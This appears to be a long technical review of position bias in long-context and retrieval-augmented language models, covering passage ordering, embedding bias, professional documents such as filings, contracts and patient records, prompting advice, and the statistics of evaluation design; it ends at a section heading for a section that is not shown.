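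Suppose putting a relevant passage in a favoured position raises accuracy by 3 points, and putting a hard distractor there lowers it by 3. If the top result is relevant for 60 percent of questions and a hard distractor for 30 percent, moving it there adds 1.8 points and subtracts 0.9, a net gain of 0.9 points that would be hard to detect. In the lawyer's case, the top two results might be the buyer's six-month notice clause and the seller's three-month one, and placing both next to the question would make the model more likely to use either.

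The explanation is plausible, but comparing passage orders can't show whether it is correct, because the gain from reordering would have been small even without cancellation. In the controlled test with five passages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 80.3 percent across the five positions and scored 82.7 percent at the best one, so always putting the relevant passage in the best position would have beaten a random order by only 2.4 points. A more direct test would remove the hard distractors from real search results and check whether order then mattered more.

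Passage order can also affect accuracy less when a model has memorised the answers. Llama-3.3-70B scored 72.1 percent without passages and 74.3 to 75.5 percent with them, so the search results added at most about 3 points on average. They added at least 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest gap between orders. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but Llama-3.3-70B's similar scores across passage orders are weak evidence about questions that a model can't answer from memory, such as those about a company's private contracts.

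The test was also limited in other ways. Passages were about 256 tokens long, so ten of them came to roughly 2,600 tokens. All the questions were in English and had short factual answers, and the models had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade the answers is probably a lesser concern, because its grades on 300 answers agreed almost perfectly with those of Llama-3.3-70B (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement).

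### Studies in which order mattered more

Other experiments found larger effects. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B was more accurate and more consistent when the most relevant documents came first or last. Cuconasu and colleagues tested the same model and found that, compared with a random order, it scored 1.3 points higher with the best match last and 0.9 points lower with it first. *Rank4Gen* (2026) found that accuracy varied substantially with the choice and order of the top five documents, even when every document was relevant. Such inputs contain no hard distractors that could cancel the benefit of a good order.

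The type and number of distractors may explain part of the disagreement. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, tested four models with three types of distractor. They found that position bias depended on the type and total number of documents, so a result for five or ten passages may not hold for fifty.

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and found that small question sets can also hide or exaggerate the effects of order. For example, suppose two orders are equally good on average but give different results on 20 percent of questions. The measured difference between them would have a standard error of 6.3 points with 50 questions and 1.2 points with 1,500. A small test could easily show a large advantage that does not exist, so designing a fair test includes deciding how to sample questions.

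Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study and attributed discrepancies to its limited range of questions and its use of language models as judges. When they used a real retriever, the effects of order and input size depended strongly on search quality and the model. They conclude that findings from idealised tests do not always transfer to real RAG systems. It is also risky to generalise from the small differences that Cuconasu and colleagues found, because order might matter more with another retriever or model.

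All these comparisons treat the passages as independent, but when passages come from one long document, their original order can carry meaning. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a simple system that retrieves passages and presents them in their original order. With GPT-4o answering the questions, the system matched or outperformed two more complex ones on three sets of questions about long texts. The systems differed in more than order, so we can't tell from this result how much the order contributed. But it suggests that a lawyer's software can keep the clauses of a contract in sequence and still perform well.

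### Answers that change while the average does not

Cao and colleagues measured how often the order of search results changes individual answers. They asked models 1,500 questions, with real search results in ranked, reversed and random order. Average accuracy was similar across the three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the ranked order, while the other models did better with the best match last.

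Each question's stability score is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its results across the three orders. If each result is either right (1) or wrong (0), a question scores 1 when all three results match and about 0.06 when one differs. An average score of 0.90 therefore means that about 11 percent of questions were right in some orders and wrong in others, and a score of 0.80 means about 21 percent. All eleven models scored above 0.80, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 0.90.

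Grading errors may explain some of these changes, since two candidate judges disagreed on 7 percent of a sample of 2,000. Cao and colleagues also found that picking the best of the three answers to each question raised accuracy considerably, and they infer that each question has its own best order. That inference goes too far, because picking the best answer in hindsight raises the score whenever answers vary, even at random.

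Answers can also change when the relevant passage stays where it is, which a position curve can't capture. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the relevant passage first among five retrieved passages and reordered the other four. The answers of several Llama and Qwen models still varied substantially, although the inputs were under 1,000 tokens.

They then trained models to give the same correct answer whatever the order of the passages. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 45.7 to 52.3 percent. The training also taught the model to say "I don't know" when it had answered wrongly in every order and no passage contained the answer, so greater stability may not explain the whole gain.

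### Position bias in the search step

The order of passages can matter only if the relevant one reaches the model. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long visual documents, compared giving a model only the right pages with giving it the top three pages from a search. With the search results, scores for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra fell by 35 to 39 points when a needed page was missing, but by only 1.9 to 4.2 points when the results included all the needed pages and a few extra ones.

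Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 26 and 20 points even when the search found every needed page. In 87 percent of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The comparison did not vary the order of the pages, so it shows the harm done by extra material, not an effect of position.

The position of information within a document can, however, affect whether the search finds that document. Many retrievers use an embedding model, which turns each document and each question into a vector. The retriever returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. If a document's vector mostly reflects its beginning, a question about a later part may not match it well.

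Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, tested this by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and trying them in different orders. They measured how similar the document's vector was to the vector of each article on its own. These are the average similarities for documents made of three articles, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction:

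| Embedding model | Language | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE | English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE | German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3 | English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3 | German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Each article appeared in every position, so differences in content can't explain the advantage of coming first. The disadvantage of coming later did not always grow with depth. In mGTE's vectors for six German articles, similarity fell from 0.66 for the first article to 0.44 for the second, then recovered to 0.61 for the fifth.

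Both models read text in both directions, so a causal mask can't be the reason. mGTE's vector comes from a special token at the start of the document, and that token attended mostly to the text just after it. When Schuhmacher and colleagues spread its attention evenly over the document, the first article's advantage shrank considerably. But attention only partly matched the similarities, so it may not be the whole cause.

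Training data seems to be another cause. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models of different designs on documents with the relevant text at the start, in the middle or at the end. Training on an even mixture of positions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 percent, while average search performance remained competitive. Some models kept part of their original bias.

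Tests of actual searches also show position bias. They measure search quality more directly than similarity between vectors does. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark that compared ten embedding models on documents of similar length, up to about 2,000 tokens. Position bias was widespread and grew with document length.

The lawyer's 60,000-token contract is too long for mGTE or jina-v3, which accept at most 8,192 tokens, so a system using either model would have to split it. Splitting it into short passages should limit the bias, because little text can come before the termination clause in its passage. If the system instead turns each long chapter into one vector, a clause near the end of a chapter may influence that vector too little for the search to find it.

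## Long documents in professional work

A lawyer who pastes a whole contract into a chat window doesn't depend on a search step, and can ask the model to quote the clause behind its answer. Suppose the model quotes the cap on the seller's liability word for word and then recommends signing. The quotation shows that the model can find the cap, but not that the cap influenced the recommendation. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured these abilities separately in company filings and found that a model can still find information long after it has lost the ability to use it.

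### A risk that the model can state but does not weigh

Liu and Liu started from the annual reports of twelve American companies. For each company they wrote one paragraph disclosing a risk with exact amounts, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They checked that the paragraph was consistent with the rest of the report, and wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to take its place. The effect of the disclosure in an input of length L is

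U(L) = D(risk, L) − average of D(neutral, L) over the five replacements

where D is the model's judgment. For open models, D was the probability of "sell" when the model had to choose between buy, hold and sell.

They then condensed each company's material into a short filing and surrounded it with unrelated accounting and legal prose, until the input grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The information about the company stayed the same, so a careful analyst would have no reason to change the judgment. These are the average effects in percentage points, with the added text before the filing:

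| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base (main model) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Inserting any paragraph shifts a model's output a little, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure this noise. The main model's response to the risk stood out from the noise at 2,000 tokens. At 8,000 it did so only when the added text came after the filing, and at 32,000 and 128,000 it did not. When asked separately what the filing said about the matter, the model still gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length, and it never reported the risk from a filing that lacked it.

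The main model still distinguished between risks to some extent. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near-default. The sell probability rose by 23 points from the mildest version to the worst in the short input, but by only 4 in the longest. The model still put pairs of versions in the right order 79 percent of the time, down from 93 percent. An investor would therefore see risks ranked roughly correctly but given almost no weight.

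Stronger models kept more of the effect. Qwen3.5-27B responded at 128,000 tokens about as much as the main model did at 2,000, but it had already lost three-quarters of its own short-input response by 8,000 tokens, so calling its loss "delayed" is an overstatement. The commercial model qwen3.8-max estimated each company's probability of default within a year. The disclosure raised that estimate by 6.1 points in the short input and 3.2 in the longest, but with twelve companies, this decline could be due to chance. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost about 80 percent of its response, and it also retrieved the facts for only seven of the twelve companies in the longest input.

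A second experiment used disclosures that twenty other companies had written themselves. Removing the disclosure from an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens changed Qwen3.5-27B's sell probability by 3.7 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 7.9. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the change was 4.2 points and the interval excluded zero. Removing the same passages from the complete filings did not change the sell probability, although the model retrieved all twenty correctly. This experiment is closer to an investor's situation, but its result is harder to interpret because a complete filing also contains other facts about the company that could reasonably outweigh one paragraph. The main model did not respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts, so the experiment could not test whether a complete filing weakens its response.

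### Length, placement and the restatement that worked

These experiments vary length, so their main result is not evidence of position bias. Liu and Liu also moved the disclosure while keeping the length fixed. In inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the disclosure had no effect on the main model even when it was 1,000 tokens from the question. In inputs of 8,000 tokens, moving it from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made almost no difference (interval −0.7 to +0.9 points). But the disclosure's whole effect at that length was under one point in the main experiment, so the test could have missed a position effect of the same size. Lengthening the input to 32,000 tokens while keeping the disclosure 1,000 tokens from the question lowered its effect by 0.8 points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

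Placement mattered much more in the assistant version of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B. In inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, the disclosure made this model 3.0 to 5.1 points less likely to recommend selling when the filing came after the added text, close to the question. When the filing came first, it made the model 0.9 to 1.9 points more likely to recommend selling at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for the reversal. The reversal deserves more attention than the flat result for the base model, because people do this kind of work with assistant models and rarely with base models.

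The clearest result about placement concerns a remedy. Liu and Liu compared several ways of preparing the main model's decision (effects in percentage points, with the added text before the filing):

| Preparation | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filing alone | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Notes on each section instead of the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Disclosure repeated word for word before the question | 0.2 | 1.3 |
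| Structured restatement before the question | 12.6 | 8.5 |

To produce the restatement, the researchers first asked the model a direct question about the matter, and it answered with amounts and status. They then placed that answer immediately before the decision question and kept the filing in the input. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was in the expected direction for all twelve companies. When the added text came after the filing, the effect was 5.5 points with the model's restatement and 5.6 points with one the researchers wrote. On complete real filings with the researchers' disclosure inserted, the restatement raised the effect from −0.4 to 4.3 points.

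The notes failed because they omitted the disclosure in all 24 tests at 2,000 tokens, where the whole filing fitted in one section, and in 21 of 24 at 128,000. The model had limited space for notes on each section and filled it with revenue, expenses and cash from the opening lines.

Extended reasoning did not help either, but Liu and Liu tested it only on qwen3.8-max. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 3.1 points without reasoning, 2.2 with a little and 0.2 with a lot. At 2,000 tokens, reasoning cut the effect from 6.1 points to about 2. The test shows that reasoning failed to strengthen the response, but it does not show that reasoning failed to repair a loss over length, because it was uncertain whether this model had one.

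The 8.5-point effect is also more than twice the disclosure's effect in the short filing without a restatement. The restatement therefore restored the disclosure's influence and added emphasis to it. Nobody has established how large the effect should be, but an investor who restates one risk and none of the company's strengths may get a recommendation that leans too far towards selling.

The main model's design may partly explain this. It combines ordinary attention with layers that compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size. When Liu and Liu replaced this summary with one from a neutral filing in 2,000-token inputs, leaving the disclosure available to attention, the disclosure's effect fell by about 65 percent. Blocking attention to the disclosure reduced the effect by 44 to 48 percent, so both routes matter. A fixed-size summary has less room for any one fact as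 the text grows, while a question that names the fact can still direct attention to it. This would explain why the model can still retrieve the fact when asked, but they did not repeat the replacement on long inputs, where the failure occurs.

### Patient records, contracts and summaries

Few studies of professional documents test position bias by moving the relevant passage. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) instead recorded where each answer appeared in hospital records. The study used clinicians' questions about records that averaged 78,000 tokens, and answers from six older models, including versions of GPT-4-32k. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5 percent, when the answer was 20 to 30 percent of the way through the patient's history, and lowest, at 37.6 percent, when it was 70 to 80 percent through, a gap of 21.9 percentage points.

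That gap is about what chance would produce. The 95 percent intervals for the two figures are 25 and 29 points wide, which implies standard errors of roughly 6 and 7.5 points. If all ten tenths of the record had the same true accuracy and similar standard errors, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 21 points on average. Basu's comparison of the middle of the record (30 to 70 percent) with the rest is less vulnerable to this problem, and there the difference was only 2.0 points. GPT-4-32k's context window of about 32,000 tokens was also too small for an average record, so a fact's position in the record may not have matched its position in the input.

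Basu's data are more useful for showing where the answers are. About 68 percent of them fell between the 10 and 90 percent marks of the records, compared with 80 percent for an even spread, so the first and last tenths together held more than their share. Most benchmarks built on natural documents lack this kind of information.

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes a test in which researchers inserted two invented sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson into 500 French medical documents and asked what colour the dinosaur was. One sentence was always a quarter of the way through the document and the other three-quarters. This tests whether a model can connect two distant facts, but the results can't show an effect of position because the positions never changed.

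A brief search up to early December 2026 found no relocation test for contracts. The search did not cover court files. In the closest study, *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models scored how similar two documents were after researchers altered one sentence. In one comparison, the position of the altered sentence changed the score by up to 16.5 points. GPT-4o's bias reversed direction for some kinds of alteration when random text surrounded the sentence. A lawyer who asks a model how much a new draft differs from the old one is giving it a similar task, but the size of the effect in real contracts remains unknown.

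Summaries pose a different problem because the user usually isn't asking about a particular passage. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) measured how faithfully models summarised each part of their input. On collections of research papers and news articles, most models were less faithful to the documents in the middle than to the first and last. On another collection, GPT-4o and Claude showed the same pattern, while Gemini did better on the middle documents but was less faithful overall. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The documents in different positions also differed in content, although the paper includes another test that changes their order.

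### What developers advise

Anthropic and OpenAI give conflicting advice on where to put the request in a long prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting documents of more than about 20,000 tokens at the top, with the question and instructions below them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both above and below the documents, or above them if they appear only once. Both companies say their advice improves performance, but neither guide gives results that readers could check. The advice may conflict because the two companies' models differ. Both approaches keep the request out of the middle of the text, where Zhang and colleagues found large losses in their maths experiment.

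In June 2026, Anthropic still put the benefit of placing the question at the end at up to 30 percent "in tests", but the November 2026 version of its advice omits the figure. The figure dates back to at least August 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it in *Long context prompting tips*. An older version of Anthropic's page also gives it and refers to Claude 3 models. "Up to" describes the best case, and without the tests behind the figure, a user can't estimate the benefit for a current model or an ordinary contract.

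OpenAI's later guides give less advice on placement. For inputs over about 10,000 tokens, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggests having the model outline the relevant sections, restate the user's constraints and quote or paraphrase details such as dates and clauses. This resembles the restatement that worked for Liu and Liu, though OpenAI gives no figures for it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains no advice on where to put long documents, but it announces that one of the company's APIs now places top-level instructions after the rest of the input. For developers who relied on the old order, changing models may therefore have moved the instructions to the other end of a long document.

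### What a user can do

**Asking for quotations first** has some published support. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a test in which the company split a government publication into sections and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about them. It then joined random sections into inputs of 70,000 to 95,000 tokens, with the relevant section at the start, in the middle or at the end. Asking the model to extract quotations before answering helped in every direct comparison. Claude 2's accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.1 percent, but that test also added worked examples from other parts of the document, so the gain cannot be attributed to the quotations alone. Accuracy for passages at the very end sometimes fell.

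Quoting adds a few hundred tokens to the model's answer, and the lawyer can search the contract for the quoted words in seconds. A match rules out an invented clause, but the lawyer still has to check whether an amendment changes the clause and whether the model drew the right conclusion. Quoting also may not be enough when the model makes a recommendation. When Liu and Liu had their main model copy out the disclosure before deciding, the effect at 128,000 tokens was 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 when it stated the amounts and status in a structured answer.

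**Restating the key facts beside the question** has the strongest evidence for questions that call for a judgment, although that evidence comes from one small base model and twelve companies. The lawyer might first ask the model what the contract says about liability, including amounts and exceptions, then check the answer and put it directly above the question of whether to sign. The contract should stay in the input. The lawyer can also type the facts by hand, because the researchers' restatement worked as well as the model's own. A restatement by a different, less capable model added only 1.3 points at 128,000 tokens, so using a cheaper model for this step may not help much.

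The second request means processing the contract again. Prompt caching, which reuses earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, can reduce this processing if the contract stays at the top and only the text below it changes. The harder limit is that the lawyer has to know which facts to ask about. A question about liability will not bring out an unusual clause on data ownership.

**Splitting the document** shortens each input, but the failure of section notes in Liu and Liu's experiment shows that the results depend heavily on the instruction. Asking the model the same specific question about every part should work better than asking for general summaries, although they did not test splitting with a specific question. Splitting also gives the model more chances to report something that isn't there. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of software for extracting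 data from patients' notes, a model returned findings for parts that contained no evidence until the users told it to return nothing in such cases. If a model wrongly reports a termination clause in 5 percent of the parts that lack one, and its errors are independent, a contract split into six parts, only one of which contains the clause, has a 23 percent chance of at least one false report.

Answering some questions also requires information from several parts at once. In the same study, the model could not count a patient's metastases across different sites and notes, and the users found no solution. The lawyer could have the same problem if the definition and the termination clause ended up in different parts.

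Leaving out irrelevant material avoids some of this, but it takes judgment. Clinical and technical staff in that study spent hours working out which notes to include. Automatic selection can fail badly. Basu gave a small model the five latest events from each patient record and 20 sentences chosen by standard search methods. The model answered at most 3.6 percent of 83 questions correctly. A filter trained on such records raised this to 25.3 percent, still far too low for clinical use.

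**Reordering the document and asking again** is the only one of these precautions aimed directly at position. On the invented curve for 100 contracts, the model was right 70 percent of the time when the termination clause was on page 68. Moving the second half of the contract in front of the first would put the clause on page 23, where accuracy was 82 percent. If errors in the two versions were independent, the answers would disagree in 37 contracts and both be wrong in about 5. But the same misleading clause would often cause both errors, so both answers could be wrong in as many as 18 contracts. A reviewer therefore needs to read the clause whenever the answers disagree, and can take agreement as reassurance but not proof.

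This check at least doubles the amount of text the model must process, and prompt caching can't help because the beginning of the prompt has changed. Like other reordering methods, it suits a folder of separate contracts better than a single contract. The evidence for it is indirect. Cao and colleagues found that reordering search results changed whether many individual answers were right, but no study has measured how many errors a lawyer would catch by reordering a contract.

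None of these steps shows whether a clause influenced a recommendation. To test this, the lawyer can adapt Liu and Liu's measure by replacing the liability cap with a neutral clause of similar length and asking for the recommendation again. Because answers can vary between runs, each version needs several. Running each version of the 60,000-token contract ten times would mean processing 1.2 million tokens, which may be worthwhile for one clause in a large deal but not for every clause in a ninety-page contract.

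## Evaluation designs that control for position

Some test designs measure the effect of position, while others only keep it from distorting the average. Suppose a model answers 61 percent of questions correctly, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on average in 2023, and the relevant passage can go in any of five places. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for five designs:

| Design | Model calls | Questions per place | Accuracy at one place | Difference between two places | Average over all places |
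|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 100 | 100, at one place | 4.9 | – | – |
| Random placement | 100 | about 20 | about 11 | about 15 | 4.9 |
| Equal numbers at each place | 100 | 20 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 questions, each at every place | 100 | 20 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 questions, each at every place | 500 | 100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

For accuracy *p* and *n* questions per position, the standard error at one position is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two positions with equal accuracy is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question at the two positions. If ρ is 1, the model gets the same questions right at both. The last two rows assume ρ = 0.8, and the others use different questions at each position, so ρ = 0.

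A test that keeps the relevant passage in one fixed position suits a system that always puts it there, but it can't detect position bias. Random placement gives every position the same chance of being used, so the average score is fair, but the curve of scores by position is mostly noise. Even a true gap of 22 points, the size of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Testing the same number of questions at each position removes the random variation in those counts, but the questions still differ between positions, and one position may get harder ones.

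Asking every question at every position keeps differences in question difficulty from distorting the comparison, because each question is compared with itself. With 100 calls, asking 20 questions at each of five positions more than halves the standard error of a difference between positions, compared with asking 100 different questions once each. The overall average is less certain, however, because 20 questions represent the model's future work less well than 100 do. Repeating the same questions is therefore better for measuring how performance changes with position, while spreading different questions across positions is better if only a fair average is needed.

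Twenty questions are too few in any case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Small samples can also hide or exaggerate the effects of order, as Gabín, Perez and Parapar found with search results.

### Orders for many passages

When several passages matter, an evaluator may want to vary all their places at once. Five passages have 120 possible orders, but rotation needs only five to put every passage in every place. Each passage moves along one place at a time, and the last returns to the front. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, rotates five answer options this way. It proves that averaging over the rotations fully cancels position bias if the bias is additive, meaning that each place raises or lowers the probability of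 whatever is there by a fixed amount. If the start of the input helps a misleading passage more than a relevant one, the effects may not cancel.

Rotation also keeps the same neighbours together. Rotating passages A, B, C and D gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. B comes directly after A in three of them, and A never comes directly after B. A Latin square is any set of orders in which each passage takes each place once, and most Latin squares leave neighbours unbalanced. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) used a four-by-four Latin square to arrange layer types in a neural network, and only 7 of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours occurred.

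A Williams square fixes this. These four orders use each place once for each passage, and each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbours occurs exactly once:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to present ten therapeutic frameworks in ten orders. It ran each order three times on each of 15 cases, for 450 runs per model, and used the same orders for every model. Testing every possible order once would have taken more than 3.6 million runs per case.

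Even a Williams square covers few of the position combinations that might matter. If a set of ten passages includes one relevant passage and one hard distractor, there are 90 ways to place those two, and ten orders can test only ten of them. An evaluator who wants to study the distance between the two passages has to choose the placements deliberately.

Balancing the orders can also conceal the bias if the evaluator publishes only the average. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) shows that, in choices between two options, a model that always picks the option labelled A will choose each option half the time across both labellings, as would a model with no preference. The paper therefore reports separately how often a model is locked onto one position. The equivalent in a relocation test is to publish the result for each position as well as the average.

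When every item in a task counts, an evaluation needs to balance the labels as well as the order. In their test with 2,000 items, Chen and colleagues also swapped which label was in the majority. Without the swap, a model that favoured the label "positive" could have looked accurate only because most of the reviews were positive.

### A worked example with ten places

The experiment by Behera and colleagues is an example of a careful paired design. They used 800 questions from the 2023 dataset and moved the relevant passage through ten positions while keeping the same nine distractors. Each question also had one floor run and one ceiling run, for a total of 12 × 800 = 9,600 runs per model.

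The uncertainty intervals for primacy and recency come from resampling whole questions. A program drew 800 questions at random from the original 800, allowing repeats, kept all ten results for each question drawn, and recalculated both measures. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the values for each measure formed its interval.

The main comparison covered a transformer and two state-space models of similar size, trained on the same text. Instead of attending to every earlier token, a state-space model carries what it has read in a running state of fixed size. These are the results as fractions of all questions, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

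| Model | Primacy | Recency | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia-2.8B) | +0.052 (0.032 to 0.072) | +0.075 (0.054 to 0.097) | 0.091 | 0.640 |
| State-space (Mamba-2.8B) | −0.001 (−0.016 to 0.014) | +0.077 (0.058 to 0.097) | 0.115 | 0.615 |
| State-space (Mamba-2 2.7B) | −0.018 (−0.034 to −0.003) | +0.105 (0.086 to 0.124) | 0.128 | 0.619 |

All three models did better with the passage at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also did better with it at the start. Mamba-2 did slightly worse with it at the start than in the middle. The three models had similar floors and ceilings, so a position effect had about the same room to appear in each.

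Behera and colleagues tested the method itself with two controls, using 200 questions and only the transformer. In the first, they moved a sham relevant passage, which replaces the real one but does not supply the answer. Primacy was 0.005, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.043. A large value would have meant that something other than the use of the evidence was producing the curve. In the second, they changed the order of the distractors, which moved average accuracy by at most 0.023. They also ran an easy lookup task on which they expected an effect, and measured one of 0.38.

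A second comparison shows why a difference between models needs its own interval. Two larger models had the same size and training data, but one was purely state-space and the other also had some attention layers. Primacy was 0.027 in the hybrid, with an interval that excluded zero, and 0.008 in the pure state-space model, with an interval that included zero. The difference between them was 0.019, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.044, so the experiment leaves open whether the models differ at all and does not show that the attention layers created the bias.

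Prompt layout mattered as much as the type of model. On 200 questions, placing the question both before and after the passages raised the primacy of a state-space model from 0.000 to 0.103. A different prompt template lowered the transformer's primacy from 0.070 to 0.005. Testing each model with only one of these prompts could have led to the opposite conclusion about which type favours the start.

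Behera and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the transformer and the state-space models also differ in depth, position encoding and other details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. The intervals account for variation from the choice of questions, but not from retraining the models. The researchers call the findings exploratory and have set aside another 1,855 questions for a later confirmation. Publishing the analysis plan before looking at those questions would make the confirmation much more convincing.

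### How chance creates a gap

Chance inflates the best-worst gap, and the average size of the error is easy to calculate when all the places are equally good.

SAS's *D2 Function* documentation defines the number needed as the average difference between the highest and lowest of *k* independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Engineers use it in quality control, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives 2.326 when *k* is 5 and 3.078 when *k* is 10.

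With 500 questions and 70 percent accuracy, the standard error at each place is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

If the results at the five places were independent, the average gap from noise alone would be 2.326 × 2.05 = 4.8 points.

Results on the same questions are not independent, because an easy sample raises accuracy at every place. This shared error has variance ρσ², where σ is the standard error, and it cancels when the lowest accuracy is subtracted from the highest. Only the remaining variance, (1 − ρ)σ², can create a gap. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how results for equally correlated values follow from the independent case. The expected gap is therefore

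2.326 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 2.326 × 2.05 × 0.447 = 2.1 points.

Li and colleagues measured exactly that English gap for GPT-5.2, using 500 questions at five places. A gap of this size is therefore not evidence of position bias on its own, but the match doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 has none, because the study did not publish the correlation. Noise alone would produce the average English gap of the study's eight models, 3.1 points, at a correlation of about 0.58.

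Anyone with the answers to the individual questions can avoid guessing the correlation. Let *D* be the share of questions that the model gets right at one place and wrong at another, averaged over pairs of places. If the places are equally good, *D* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), and the expected gap from noise becomes

2.326 × √(*D* / 2*n*)

In the example, a correlation of 0.8 means that *D* is 8.4 percent. The more answers a model changes, the noisier its gap, so a model that changes many can have a large gap by chance.

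Testing more places makes the problem worse. With ten places instead of five, the same calculation gives 6.3 points for independent results and 2.8 for correlated ones. Gaps from tests with different numbers of places or questions therefore cannot be compared directly.

The measured accuracy at the worst position has the same flaw, since the lowest of several measurements is usually too low. In the correlated example, it would average about 1.1 points below the true value. Resampling the questions and taking the lowest accuracy each time does not help, because it repeats the selection. A simple remedy is to find the worst position with half the questions and measure its accuracy with the other half. The resulting confidence interval is valid, but wider because it uses fewer questions.

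To test the curve as a whole, an evaluator can shuffle the position labels within each question thousands of times and recalculate the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator can also choose the comparison in advance, such as start against middle. Primacy and recency can be negative or positive, so noise doesn't bias them in one direction.

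### Using the questions, not the answers, as the sample

An experiment that tests each of 800 questions at ten positions produces 8,000 answers, but they are not independent. If the correctness of answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.8 between positions, treating the answers as independent makes the confidence interval for average accuracy just over a third of its correct width. It also makes the interval for a difference between two positions more than twice as wide as it should be, because it ignores the shared difficulty of the questions, and the analysis can then miss a real position effect.

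Resampling whole questions avoids both errors, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes it as the standard remedy when results come in groups. That paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Sometimes the group is larger than a question. If a law firm asks ten questions about each of 50 contracts, it should resample contracts, since one badly scanned contract could spoil all ten answers.

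Resampling also implies a choice about what the test is for. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The lawyer cares about future contracts, so the interval has to account for chance in which questions were selected for the test.

A second kind of noise comes from the model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. At about 50 percent accuracy, the difference must be 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Pairing the problems and averaging many answers to each reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang found that in paired comparisons, noise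 from repeated answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. The same could be true when comparing two positions in one model's input, in which case asking each question several times would make the position curve more precise without any new questions.

### Answers that change

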